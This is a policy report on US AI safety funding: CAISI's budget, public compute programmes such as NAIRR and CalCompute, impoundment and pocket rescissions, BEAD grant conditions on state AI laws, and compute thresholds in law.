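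That last category may have grown. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. If the ban lasts, CAISI cannot produce the reports that NIST proposes to use to measure the value of the increase. In April the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. CAISI's tests also seem to have had little influence on the administration's decision to impose export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable.

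Transformer argues that CAISI lacks authority and influence as well as money, since neither developers nor the rest of the government has to listen to it. The article relies partly on unnamed sources, but its main point doesn't depend on them. With $100 million, CAISI could test more models more thoroughly, but it still couldn't delay the release of any of them.

### After 11 December

When the current continuing resolution expires, another one "appears inevitable", according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*. If it ran until 31 March, as the White House wants, and made no exception for CAISI, the office would have about $5 million for the first half of the fiscal year, the same rate as in 2026. A continuing resolution's usual ban on new activities would probably delay the chip-security grants in the House report until Congress passed a full-year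 bill.

If Congress passed that bill at the end of March with the House committee's figure, CAISI would have up to $10 million for the remaining six months, twice what it had for the first six. With the president's figure, it would have $22 million. CAISI could hardly recruit 34 people and put them to good use by September, but NIST would not necessarily lose the unspent money, since it carried money forward from 2025. Congress might also never pass a full-year bill. It funded these agencies through a continuing resolution for all of fiscal 2025, and if it did so again, CAISI would have about $10 million for a fourth year.

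The choice is partly about who will control the negotiations. Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026) reports that Tom Cole, the Republican chairman of the House Appropriations Committee, wants to finish as many full-year bills as possible. Patty Murray, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, prefers to extend current funding into early 2027, when Democrats will lead both appropriations committees and have more say over spending, including CAISI's budget. Lofgren's support for $100 million is encouraging for CAISI, but her committee only authorises the money, which the House Appropriations Committee would still have to provide.

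If Congress passes nothing, funding will lapse on 12 December, which Trapnell counts as the third lapse of the year. CAISI would have to suspend most of its testing unless it could draw on money left over from earlier years. Developers could keep releasing models in the meantime, because no federal law requires them to wait for CAISI's results.

### Comparisons abroad and at home

Transformer reports that the UK's AI Security Institute has almost six times the funding of CAISI, its US counterpart, and more than three times the staff. Since CAISI gets $10 million a year, this implies a little under $60 million for the UK institute, and probably one and a half to two times as much per employee. Money left over after salaries matters because testing a large model takes a great deal of computing.

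The British institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and, like CAISI, has no direct regulatory powers. Even so, it seems to get more done than CAISI. The safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published for their GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable models list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. The developers chose what to list, so this is weak evidence about what CAISI found. Money may be only part of the explanation. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI, which gives the institute's findings a route to the top of government that CAISI's findings lack.

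The European Union's AI Office differs from both because it can compel developers to cooperate. It is part of the European Commission, which under the AI Act can demand information from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and impose fines. The AI Office also does other work, such as promoting the use of AI in Europe, so its total budget would be a poor measure of what Europe spends on testing.

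The Bureau of Industry and Security, which is in the same department as CAISI, is a better comparison for an office with rules to enforce. It administers American export controls, including those on AI chips. Its budget for 2026 is $235 million, and the president wants to raise that to $450 million, nearly 17 times his request for CAISI. The bureau handles many goods besides chips, but its budget gives some idea of what it costs to run a regulatory system rather than a testing laboratory that developers may ignore.

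The companies' own resources are far larger. The Great American AI Act draft would put its heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Even the smallest such company would take in at least 50 times CAISI's present budget and five times the $100 million that Obernolte wants. Revenue does not measure how much a company spends, however, on safety or anything else. A tester also does not need to match the resources of the firm it tests, because examining a finished model takes far less computing than training it. The gap matters most for recruitment, because CAISI and the developers are competing for the same few people.

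### Grants for outside research

Most of CAISI's money supports work that the government directs. Outside researchers would get little of the proposed increase, which includes about $800,000 for grants and $3 million for research and development contracts. The chip-security grants in the House report are for outsiders, but they fund work on hardware, which could help the government enforce export rules or a future compute ceiling but wouldn't show how to make models safer. The House committee also provides up to $6 million for standards on screening orders for synthetic DNA. That money isn't labelled as AI safety, but it could do much to stop someone from acting on a model's dangerous advice.

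University researchers depend more on the National Science Foundation (NSF), a primary federal funder of nonmedical university research. It received $8.75 billion for 2026. The president has asked Congress to cut that by $4.8 billion, or 55%, while the Senate committee's draft would keep it at $8.8 billion. The proposed cut is about 300 times the proposed increase for CAISI. If only one NSF dollar in 300 supports AI safety research, a cut spread evenly across the agency would remove about as much safety funding as CAISI would gain. The loss would fall on researchers who can choose what they study and publish it without the administration's permission.

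Restoring NSF's budget would not guarantee money for AI safety research, because the foundation could spend it on other sciences. Congress could reserve a share for safety by law. It required the Human Genome Project, the effort to read all of human DNA, to spend a minimum percentage of its budget on research into the ethical and legal questions the work raised. Under such a rule, legislators who expand a programme also increase funding for the study of its risks without a separate fight, though that funding also falls if they cut the programme.

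NIST puts its AI funding for 2026 at $56 million. A law reserving at least 25% of that for testing frontier models would have guaranteed $14 million, more than the $10 million (at most 18%) that CAISI was allowed. The president's request would raise NIST's AI funding to $73 million and CAISI's to $27 million, which already exceeds the roughly $18 million the law would guarantee. The law would therefore matter in years when the president or the appropriators lost interest in testing.

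Reserving a share also has drawbacks. NIST would have to spend the money even if it received few good proposals, unless the law let its director waive the requirement in such years. A director who disliked the work could then waive it every year, so Congress should require the director to justify each waiver publicly. How the law defines the protected work would matter just as much. If "testing frontier models" included measuring how well they write computer code, NIST could meet the whole requirement without running any tests for dangerous abilities.

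## Public computing power for researchers

A government can give AI safety researchers computing power as well as money. It can buy machines, rent time on commercial ones, or accept capacity donated by companies. Researchers then apply for a share of the computing time.

### Buying, renting and accepting gifts

UK Research and Innovation, Britain's national research funder, is putting £76 million into computing centres at four universities, according to ITPro's *Four national compute resources launched for cutting-edge science and research*. The money pays for equipment and for five years of expert support, up to 2031. The £19.5 million machine at University College London will have more than 37,000 general-purpose cores, the kind found in ordinary computers, whereas developers train large AI models on graphics processors such as the Nvidia A100. The machine is a sensible purchase for much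 of science, but a legislature that funds "compute" without specifying the kind of chip may get little that can train a language model.

In the United States, NSF rents some of the computing power it provides to researchers. It gave $20 million to CloudBank 2.0, which is led by the University of California, San Diego, and connects researchers to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other cloud companies. According to Biz New Orleans' *National Science Foundation Expands Access to the Cloud*, about 500 projects a year are expected to use the service for five years. Renting avoids the wait for a new building and lets researchers move to better chips as they appear, but it leaves the government without a machine when the money runs out.

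Whether buying or renting chips costs less depends mostly on how heavily they are used. Suppose that owning a chip costs $50,000 over five years, including electricity and staff, and that renting a similar one costs $2 an hour. The two cost the same at 25,000 hours of use, or 57% of the hours in five years. A national centre with a queue of users should therefore buy, while a small programme whose users all want chips in the month before a conference deadline should rent.

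Neither scheme needed its own law. NSF has had a general power to support research since 1950, and the British funder has a similar power under a 2017 act, so each scheme could go ahead once it had the money.

A federal agency generally needs permission from Congress to keep gifts, because otherwise it could use donations to spend more than Congress had approved. The Great American AI Act draft would let the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), the federal scheme for researchers, accept cash, services and property from companies, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

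In October 2026 a new company called National Compute planned to make such a gift to the Trump administration, in the form of $100 million in computing credits. Antena 3's *O companie nouă donează Casei Albe 100 de milioane de dolari* relayed the news from Politico, which relied on two unnamed sources. The credits work like prepaid vouchers that can be used only for computing, and at face value they are worth five times the CloudBank grant. They are meant for the Genesis Mission, a government programme that uses AI to speed up scientific discovery. A donor who can choose the programme has some say over what publicly supported researchers study, and does not have to give again the next year.

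### NAIRR

The National Science Foundation (NSF) has led the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot since 2024. Axios (2024) reported that NSF planned to run the pilot for two years and to offer data, software and training as well as computing power. CloudBank supplies some of the pilot's rented computing power and distributes contributions from private partners.

Researchers who want cloud time through CloudBank apply to the NAIRR pilot or to ACCESS, NSF's older programme for sharing advanced computers. The programme then matches each project with a resource that meets its technical needs at a reasonable cost. A group that needs one chip for a few hundred hours may be given a quite different machine from a group that needs a hundred chips at once.

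The NAIRR pilot has no statute of its own, so it depends on NSF's general budget and on gifts. If Congress cut NSF's budget by as much as the president wants, NSF could protect the pilot only by cutting other research more deeply.

The CREATE AI Act, H.R. 2385, would write NAIRR into law. Jay Obernolte, the sponsor of the CAISI bill, introduced it on 26 March 2025, and LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) counts 26 Democrats and nine Republicans among its sponsors. An NSF office would choose an organisation by competition to run NAIRR day to day, according to PolicyRisk's *CREATE AI Act of 2025*. A committee led by the White House science office would oversee it. Users would have to be based in the United States, and Nextgov's *New bill would codify an AI resource piloted under Biden* (2025) lists students, teachers and small businesses among them.

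The House Science Committee approved the bill by 29 votes to 0 on 25 June 2026. The committee's record shows two amendments, one making technical changes and one requiring NAIRR's resources to work together. An earlier CREATE AI Act also got through committee in both chambers in 2024, but Congress never passed it.

By 17 September 2026 the new version had not reached the House floor either. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte said that day the House could combine it with related bills and vote on the package in December. If Congress does not pass the bill by early January, Obernolte will have to reintroduce it. The bill would give NAIRR a permanent structure and make it harder for a future administration to abolish NAIRR. But because it is an authorising bill, appropriators would still decide how many chips NAIRR could afford.

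### CalCompute

California's SB 53 sets up a consortium of 14 people, including academics, technical experts and labour representatives, to study a public cloud computing cluster called CalCompute that would preferably sit within the University of California. The consortium must report by 1 January 2027 on what the cluster would cost, who should run it and who should be allowed to use it, and it dissolves on delivering the report. The law does not order anyone to build the cluster, and the legislature would have to decide after the report whether to pay for it.

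The law does not fund even the consortium. The last clause of the section, as enacted by the California Legislature, makes the whole section "operative only upon an appropriation in a budget act, or other measure". Until the legislature appropriates money for this purpose, nobody has to appoint the members or write the report.

A bill is easier to pass when its computing provisions depend on a later appropriation. Encode (2025), an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, argued that the CalCompute provisions caused no additional state cost because of this condition. That is correct, but it also means the provisions produced no computing power. A fiscal analysis for the California Legislature described the cost of running CalCompute as unknown but potentially significant, so legislators could support the idea without knowing its cost. SB 1047, the broader AI safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed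 in 2024, had the same condition in its later text.

No state budget appears to have met the condition since. The California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Budget Act of 2026* (2026) summarises a budget of $351.7 billion and mentions items as small as $250,000, but does not mention CalCompute. In May, the same committee's *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda* (2026) listed five items for the Government Operations Agency, which would host the consortium, and none was for CalCompute. This evidence is not conclusive, because the legislature amended the budget through AB 113 at the start of September and could have added a small sum for CalCompute then.

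If the money comes in a later budget, the agency will start its report after the deadline has passed, unless the legislature also changes the date.

A volunteer coalition of University of California students, alumni and faculty, which describes the scheme in *What Is CalCompute?*, has been researching the report without waiting for the state. In 2026 it asked for about $13,700 in donations under the name CalCompute, $10,000 to rent computing power and the rest to pay for AI models to help with research and writing. The volunteers may well produce something useful, but they cannot replace the consortium, because the law requires state officials to appoint its members.

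California's public colleges are building computing capacity without CalCompute. About 20 community college districts and university campuses already share AI computing over a fibre network, according to CalMatters' *Why California’s universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026). The community colleges want $21 million from the state next year to expand this work. They mainly hope to replace commercial chatbots with cheaper ones that give them more control over student data. The University of California is considering something similar but has not made a formal proposal. The same machines could run safety experiments, but the colleges' stated aims don't give those experiments priority.

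### What a public allocation can do

CloudBank's figures suggest that a typical project gets roughly $8,000 of computing a year. This estimate divides $20 million by 2,500 project-years and assumes that all the money is spent on machine time. Some projects will get far more, and gifts and government-owned machines add to the total.

At $2 an hour, $8,000 rents one A100 chip for 4,000 hours. At a third of its top speed, the chip performs about 3.7 × 10^17 floating-point operations (FLOP) an hour, so the whole allocation provides about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP.

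That is about 1/67,000 of a 10^26 FLOP training run, the size at which California's frontier rules begin to apply. The entire CloudBank grant would cover less than 4% of one such run.

Many safety experiments need far less compute than a frontier training run. Running a trained model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, while training takes about 6. The table applies these figures to four invented experiments and, for comparison, the frontier run.

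| Work | FLOP | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a 70-billion-parameter model 10,000 questions, at 2,000 tokens each | 2.8 × 10^18 | 7 | $15 |
| Train the same model further on 100 million tokens | 4.2 × 10^19 | 112 | $220 |
| Train a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 20 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10^20 | 320 | $640 |
| Have the 70-billion-parameter model attempt 10,000 long tasks, at a million tokens each | 1.4 × 10^21 | 3,700 | $7,500 |
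| Train a frontier model | 10^26 | 267 million | $530 million |

Newer chips do more work per dollar, so real costs may be lower, but the gap between the experiments and the frontier run would remain enormous.

A public allocation is large enough to work on serious safety questions. The first two experiments together could show whether a model that refuses to help with weapons still refuses after somebody has trained it further. A group could repeat both about 30 times within its $8,000, using different training data each time. For the third experiment, it could train a dozen small models that differ in one respect and see which learn to deceive.

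The fourth experiment tests how agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, behave when nobody is watching. Developers increasingly sell such models. One set of tests would use nearly the whole allocation, and it could easily need more computing power than the table shows, because chips are usually less efficient at generating text than at training models. If agents pose the main danger, safety researchers will need larger allocations than the averages suggest.

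Some questions need more computing power than public funding is likely to provide. Researchers can show that a safety method works on a small model, but they need access to a very large model to check that it also works at that scale. Small experiments are still useful for discarding methods that fail even on small models.

### Whether it makes AI safer

Obernolte told the committee in June that without NAIRR, advanced research might happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies, according to Roll Call. This matters for safety because a professor can build a career on finding flaws that the company behind a product has reasons to keep quiet about. Public computing also trains people outside the companies, and CAISI badly needs them.

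Chris Lupo, who directs the school of applied computing at Cal Poly San Luis Obispo, told CalMatters that researchers who run their own models don't have to worry that a company will change the model in the middle of an experiment. If a model no longer exists, nobody can repeat a safety experiment done on it, and the result is worth much less.

However, none of these schemes appears to be legally required to reserve computing time for safety work. CalCompute came closest in an early draft of SB 1047. According to the California Legislature's digest, that draft gave the cluster a "primary focus" on research into the safe and secure deployment of large models. Under SB 53's weaker wording, CalCompute is supposed to advance AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable", which almost any applicant could claim to do. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's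 *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) said that the cluster would support safety testing, but the enacted CalCompute section does not mention testing.

Without a reserve, public computing could speed up AI development. The chips used to test a model can also be used to improve it, and a small business may want them only for that. Some supporters see faster development as the purpose. Anjney Midha, a co-founder of National Compute, said that there should be thousands more companies like Anthropic and OpenAI. That would give users more choice, but a safety regulator would have to watch thousands more developers.

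The direct risk is small at present, because an allocation of 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP cannot produce a frontier model. The more serious risk is indirect: a researcher with a modest allocation might publish a way to train models with half the computing power, which would help every large developer. Safety discoveries spread in the same way, so the net effect on risk depends on which projects get computing time.

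A reserve would be cheap. If NSF set aside 20% of CloudBank's money for safety, it would cost $800,000 a year, enough for 100 average projects. An agency can sometimes carry unspent money into the next year, but unused machine time is lost, so the scheme should release reserved hours to other researchers if no good safety project has claimed them a few weeks beforehand.

Whoever allocates the computing time would also need a narrow definition of safety work, for the same reason as with reserved money. A sensible test is whether the project would still be worth doing if it made no model more capable. Some good projects would fail this test, since research into how models reach their answers can help with both safety and capability, but those projects could compete for the other 80%.

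Even a generous reserve of public computing power would leave researchers mostly studying open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A University of California spokesman told CalMatters that OpenAI's models are more advanced than open-weight ones. Researchers can pay to query OpenAI's models, but they cannot examine their parameters or freely retrain them.

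## Making the executive spend what the legislature voted

Testing offices, research grants and public computing all depend on the executive branch to commit and pay out the money Congress appropriates. Delaying or refusing to do so is called impoundment. President Trump impounded foreign aid in 2025 and domestic grants in 2026, and the courts have not yet settled whether his method was lawful.

### Following $20 million

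Suppose a full-year spending law takes effect on 31 March 2027 and provides $20 million for testing AI models, the amount Obernolte's bill would authorise for CAISI each year. The money is available until 30 September.

The Commerce Department cannot commit any of the money until the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, apportions it by deciding how much the department may commit in each quarter or on each project. OMB usually does this within 30 days of enactment. Apportionment is meant to stop agencies from using up a year's money before the year ends, so OMB has a legitimate reason to hold some back. It can also release the money in small instalments or ask for a spending plan first, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether it is being cautious or obstructing the spending.

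The department then assigns the money to its testing office, which obligates it by hiring people, signing contracts or awarding grants. An obligation is a legally binding commitment to pay, as the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional and Executive Roles in Spending* (2025) explains. The $20 million expires after 30 September, so the office must obligate it by then, but it can pay the resulting bills over the next five years.

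The schedule is tight even when everybody cooperates. If OMB takes 30 days and choosing a contractor takes three months, the office signs the contract at the end of July. A two-month delay at any step would use up the rest of the fiscal year.

| Stage | Who acts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Apportionment | OMB | OMB releases the money late, in small instalments or with conditions |
| Assignment | Commerce Department | The department gives some of the money to other work, where the law allows it |
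| Obligation | Testing office | The office commits too little by 30 September, and the rest expires |
| Payment | Testing office and Treasury | The office cancels a contract or grant before the work is finished |

### The rules against overspending

An appropriation usually limits the amount, time and purpose of spending, and a general statute enforces each limit. The testing office would violate the Antideficiency Act by signing a $25 million contract, even if everyone expected Congress to supply the other $5 million later. The Time Statute would bar the office from using this year's money for next year's salaries, and the Purpose Statute would bar the department from spending the testing money on advertising American AI abroad.

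Officials who knowingly and wilfully breach the Antideficiency Act commit a crime and face up to two years in prison. Courts can also stop spending on a forbidden purpose. In October 2026 a federal judge blocked publicly funded television advertisements for President Trump because they probably violated a congressional ban on propaganda, as Foretek reports in *DC Judge Finds Trump Ads Likely Broke Propaganda Ban* (2026).

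The Purpose Statute does little to protect an activity that shares its funding with others. If Congress provided $20 million for "AI standards and testing", the department could spend it all on standards. Similarly, CAISI's 2026 funding has no minimum, so NIST could give it very little without impounding anything.

### The rules against underspending

Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act in 1974, after President Nixon refused to spend large sums on programmes he disliked. The act lets a president propose delaying or cancelling spending, but he must do so in a special message to Congress.

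The executive may lawfully delay, or defer, spending only for limited reasons, such as providing for contingencies or saving money through greater efficiency. Disliking a programme is not one of them, as Bobby Kogan, an OMB adviser under President Biden, told Talking Points Memo (*Russ Vought Insists He Has a Neat Trick to Override Congress*).

A cancellation, or rescission, needs a new law. The president can freeze the money for 45 days of continuous congressional session while Congress considers his request. If Congress does nothing, he must then release the money. A bill approving the request gets a fast track, and senators cannot filibuster it. Congress used this process to approve about $9 billion of rescissions in 2025, according to the Cato Institute's *Congress Should Put an End to Pocket Rescissions* (2026).

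GAO, Congress's auditor, polices the Impoundment Control Act. If its head, the Comptroller General, finds that the president is unlawfully withholding money, he reports this to Congress and can sue after a waiting period. Before 2025, a Comptroller General had sued only once, in 1975. The act has no criminal penalty for withholding money, whereas officials who willfully overspend an appropriation can be prosecuted under a separate law.

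### The pocket rescission

A president can try to get around the 45-day rule by sending his message so late that the money expires during the freeze. Suppose by 25 September the testing office has committed $8 million and is about to sign contracts for the other $12 million. The president asks Congress to cancel the $12 million and freezes it. Five days later the fiscal year ends, and the money expires even though Congress never voted on the request.

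President Trump used a pocket rescission to cancel $4.9 billion of foreign aid in August 2025, the first in nearly 50 years. On 25 September 2026 he used another to cancel $810 million in 11 domestic accounts, after the House had left Washington until November. The largest item was about $567 million for refugees and other non-citizens. NEPM's *What to know about the $810 million in spending canceled* (2026) lists tens of millions of dollars in cancelled funding for research and nonprofit grant programmes concerned with climate change or with racial and gender minorities.

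The administration argues that the act allows a freeze of up to 45 days and does not forbid one near the end of the year. GAO rejected this argument on 29 September. The act requires the president to make the money available again unless Congress approves the cancellation, and GAO concluded that he cannot avoid that duty by waiting for the money to expire, according to Boston 25 News' *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending*. OMB's director, Russell Vought, replied that GAO had become "hyper partisan" and changed its position depending on who held the White House, Steptoe reports.

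GAO has the better argument. On the administration's reading, a president could cancel any expiring appropriation without a vote by waiting long enough, and the act's 45-day limit would protect only money he tried to cancel early. The libertarian Cato Institute called the 2026 spending wasteful but still opposed the method, though it blamed Congress for leaving the gap in the act open for decades.

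### Who can sue

Foreign aid groups challenged the 2025 withholding, and on 3 September a district court ordered the government to commit about $10.5 billion before the funds expired, including $4 billion covered by the president's message. On 26 September the Supreme Court, in *Department of State v. AIDS Vaccine Advocacy Coalition* (2025), suspended the order for the $4 billion. The Court found it sufficiently likely that the Impoundment Control Act prevents private groups from using the general law on agency conduct to enforce appropriations, and that the harm to the president's conduct of foreign affairs appeared to outweigh the harm to the groups. The majority stressed that its view was preliminary, but the money expired four days later.

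The government argued in the Department of State's *Reply in Support of Application for Partial Stay* (2025) that courts should stay out of a "quintessentially political" process between Congress and the president. Justice Kagan, writing for the three dissenters, answered that the act expressly preserves "the claims or defenses of any party to litigation concerning any impoundment". Government lawyers had accepted such suits only a month earlier. She also pointed out that states, organisations and individuals had brought more than 60 suits against Nixon's impoundments, which helped Congress win that dispute. Courts usually decided those cases on whether the particular law required the spending or merely allowed it.

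The 2026 dispute will test how much the foreign-affairs reasoning mattered, because all the money is domestic. Roll Call's *Court challenges mount over Trump's funding clawback* (2026) reports that at least seven states sued in California, an association of education grantees sued over $24.9 million, and housing groups sued over $56 million in counselling grants. The judge in the housing case paused the cancellation deadline. *Administration Again Illegally Impounds Federal Funds*, a critical account from the left-leaning Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, reports that no court had upheld a pocket rescission on the merits by 7 October.

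Funding for an office like CAISI would be harder to defend in court than these grants. A housing charity can show a judge what it has lost. If the administration withheld the $12 million for testing contracts, the office could not sue its own government, and a company that had hoped to win a contract would have a weak claim. Members of the public could not normally sue over the lost tests either, because a general interest in safer AI is not enough to bring a case. The Comptroller General might be the only plaintiff with a clear right to sue, but with five days left he would not have time.

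Congress can reduce this risk when it writes the appropriation. If the $20 million were available for two years, a freeze in the first September would still leave most of the second year to spend it. A "not less than" clause also helps because it gives a court a definite duty to enforce.

Changing the act itself is harder. Senators Patty Murray and Jeff Merkley proposed to cancel the latest pocket rescission and forbid rescission requests within 90 days of when the funds expire, but Ron Johnson, the Republican chairman of the Senate Budget Committee, blocked them. Lau and colleagues count 56 Democratic Senate seats from January, four short of the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Trump could also veto a separate bill, so a clause in a spending bill that he needs would have a better chance.

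### Cancelling grants after the award

A researcher with a signed grant has more secure funding than one still waiting for a decision, but the government can try to terminate the grant. No case about AI safety funding appears to have reached the courts, so the closest comparisons are disputes over funding for other research.

In *Trump v. Thakur*, University of California researchers challenged grant terminations made under the president's orders against diversity programmes. On 16 November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal, which left in place an injunction for researchers whom the government had probably punished for their viewpoint. According to The Legal 500's *DEI-Related Grant Terminations Remain Blocked After Supreme Court Declines To Review* (2026), researchers without a free-speech claim must take what are essentially contract disputes to the Court of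 Federal Claims. That court mainly awards money, so a researcher might win compensation long after her team had dispersed.

A Massachusetts case may give grantees more protection. On 3 December a federal appeals court refused to suspend a judgment that effectively bars the administration from ending awarded grants based solely on the president's current priorities, as Ferrarin reports in *1st Circ. Won't Halt Mass. Ruling Foiling Grant Terminations* (2026). The government's appeal continues. If the judgment survives, a new president uninterested in AI safety would find it harder to cancel a predecessor's safety grants, but could still decline to award new ones.

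The government can also end a case by withdrawing the challenged policy. In 2025 OMB announced a pause on a wide range of federal grants and loans and then rescinded it. The appeals court in Washington later set aside the injunction against the pause because the dispute was moot, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Voids Block On OMB Funding Freeze*. In a split decision, the same court left in place an injunction against freezing $20 billion in clean-energy grants, after one of its panels had ruled the other way (Law360, *DC Circ. Leaves EPA Grant Injunction Intact*). A small laboratory can seldom wait for litigation like this to be resolved.

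### Plans, hearings and audits

Lawsuits usually start when the money is already at risk, so Congress uses other controls to find problems earlier. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* for fiscal 2027 gives a good example, although it accompanies a different bill from the one that funds CAISI. Each agency must submit an operating plan within 45 days of enactment, showing how much it will spend on each item for which Congress or its committees specified a dollar amount.

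The plan then serves as a baseline. If a department has listed $20 million for AI testing and later wants to spend $5 million of it on standards, it must explain the change to the committees. Moving money within an account like this is called reprogramming, while moving it to another account is called a transfer. The committees can demand notice of either, but they probably cannot constitutionally demand a veto, because Congress can change an appropriation only by passing another law.

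The statement also directs agencies to consult the committee at least four weeks before announcing certain decisions, to list grants whose scheduled renewals are late, and to report at the end of the year on who received competitive grants. With such reports, a committee could notice in May that the testing office had signed nothing. Early notice would have been useful in 2026, when, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, the administration withheld the money for months before sending its message.

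Hearings put officials' promises on the record. Community Networks' *Lawmakers Press Trump Admin To Stop Waffling On BEAD ‘Non Deployment Funds’* reports that in February 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick assured a Senate subcommittee that leftover federal broadband money would go to the states and not back to the Treasury. Keith's *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2026) reports that in late September the states were still waiting to hear how they could use all of it, and senators were still asking. From January, Democratic committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas, which can force officials to produce documents about a delay but not to sign a contract.

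GAO's audits and legal opinions have a similar limit. GAO found that the law required the agency responsible for the same broadband programme to submit the administration's changes to Congress, and that it had not done so. According to Cooley's *GAO Opinion Complicates NTIA’s BEAD ‘Benefit of the Bargain’ Rule* (2025), investors should therefore not treat the grants as settled. Such an opinion does not release money, but it gives lawyers and lenders a reason to press the agency.

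### The broadband money and state AI laws

In 2021 Congress provided $42.45 billion for the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme to bring fast internet to places without it. The statute divides the money among the states by formula, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, approves their spending plans. After the Trump administration changed the rules to cut building costs, about $21 billion remained.

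On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that uses this remainder to discourage state regulation of AI. It directs the Commerce Department to make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the money "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", a condition Congress never voted for.

Congress can attach conditions to grants if the conditions are clear, relate to the federal interest in the programme, do not break another constitutional rule and are not coercive. An agency needs authority from Congress to do the same. The Congressional Research Service notes that appellate courts have said this clarity must "come directly from the statute", so an agency cannot supply it afterwards.

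The administration can point to NTIA's duty to decide whether a state's proposed use of the money is "in the public interest" and serves the purposes of the act. It can argue that AI services create demand for fast networks, so state laws that hold back AI reduce the value of the networks BEAD pays for. The statute also allows spending on "any use" that NTIA finds necessary to the programme's goals.

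McGrail (2026) sets out the states' reply in *The AI Preemption Executive Order's BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles*. He works for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, but presents the administration's case fairly. The statute requires NTIA to judge how a state will spend its grant, not what other laws the state has. Its list of permitted uses concerns cables, maps, devices and connections. If a state fails to use its share, NTIA must redistribute the money by the original formula, a rule that would mean little if NTIA could bar states for other reasons. The administration's theory also has no obvious limit, since it would let NTIA punish states for regulating cryptocurrency, which also uses the internet. And courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims power over a question as large as national AI policy.

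The states have much the stronger case on the text, but they have difficulty getting a court to decide it. The BEAD statute exempts NTIA from the usual law on judicial review, sends challenges to one court in Washington, and requires that court to uphold NTIA's decisions unless they involve corruption, fraud or similar misconduct. States can argue that a decision outside NTIA's powers was not made under the statute, but McGrail warns that the Supreme Court has recently read that kind of exception narrowly.

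Coercion would be a weaker argument for the states. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a funding condition that threatened more than 10% of a state's budget, while McGrail estimates that even the states with the most at stake here would lose 2 to 3% of a year's spending.

House Democrats called the condition "a clear impoundment of appropriated funds" in a March 2026 letter to NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Roth* (2026). They are right if the money stays unspent. If NTIA gave one state's share to others, the better objection would be that it had broken the formula. Congress made the BEAD money available until spent, so it cannot lapse through a pocket rescission. But without an expiry date, NTIA also has no deadline forcing it to decide.

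NTIA has used that freedom. It missed a March target for naming the ineligible states. Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026) reports that in September NTIA released some money for a new round of building projects and left the rest for later guidance. No state appears to have sued over the AI condition by early December, probably because NTIA has not yet told any state that it is ineligible. No court appears to have ruled on the order either.

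The uncertainty has affected state legislatures even without a ruling. Missouri legislators hesitated over a bill on liability for harm caused by AI because they feared losing $900 million, and Louisiana representatives stopped work on four bills after hearing that the White House opposed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Missouri Lawmakers Fear AI BIll Could Jeopardize Non-Deployment Funds* (2026). NTIA's chief of staff had said that the agency was looking at only "a handful of states", but until it names those states, many others also have reason to be careful.

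The threat may also spread beyond broadband, because the order requires agencies to consider putting similar conditions on their other discretionary grants (ISE Magazine, *New Executive Order Ties State AI Laws to BEAD Non-Deployment Funding*). Public universities belong to their states, so if research grants carried such a condition, a university could lose its AI safety funding because its state had passed an AI safety law.

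A related dispute could reach a judge first. In November California accepted $1.42 billion of BEAD money but rejected NTIA's condition that it stop applying its net neutrality law to companies that receive the grants. That law forbids internet providers to block or slow lawful traffic. NTIA replied that California's letter of objection is not part of the contract. UA.News' *California accepts $1.42bn while preserving net neutrality laws* reports that the state will not sign agreements with providers until the two sides resolve this, and that it may sue. A ruling that NTIA cannot add such a condition unless Congress clearly authorizes it would help any state that later loses money over its AI laws.

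## Legal ceilings on developers' computing power

A compute ceiling needs public money only for enforcement. The main difficulty is choosing what to limit, because each option binds different people and leaves different gaps. The legislature could cap the operations in a single training run, the operations a company uses over a year, or the chips a company holds. It could instead require a licence for large runs or ban the construction of new data centres.

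### The figures already in law

The compute figures in today's AI laws are thresholds, so exceeding them is legal. Heim and Koessler explain that in the EU, a provider whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission within two weeks but can contest the presumption of systemic risk. If it shows that the model is not dangerous despite its size, the extra duties for systemic-risk models no longer apply. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, according to CSIS.

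CSIS reports that American state laws regulating AI developers use training compute, compute cost or revenue to define which developers have duties. California's training compute threshold is 10^26 operations. By June 2026, Illinois had approved S.B. 315, which is similar to the California and New York laws but requires the outside evaluation that they leave optional.

The 10^26 figure comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in 2025. The order required developers to report training runs above that figure to the government, and set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. When Heim and Koessler wrote in July 2024, no developer had officially reported a general model above 10^26.

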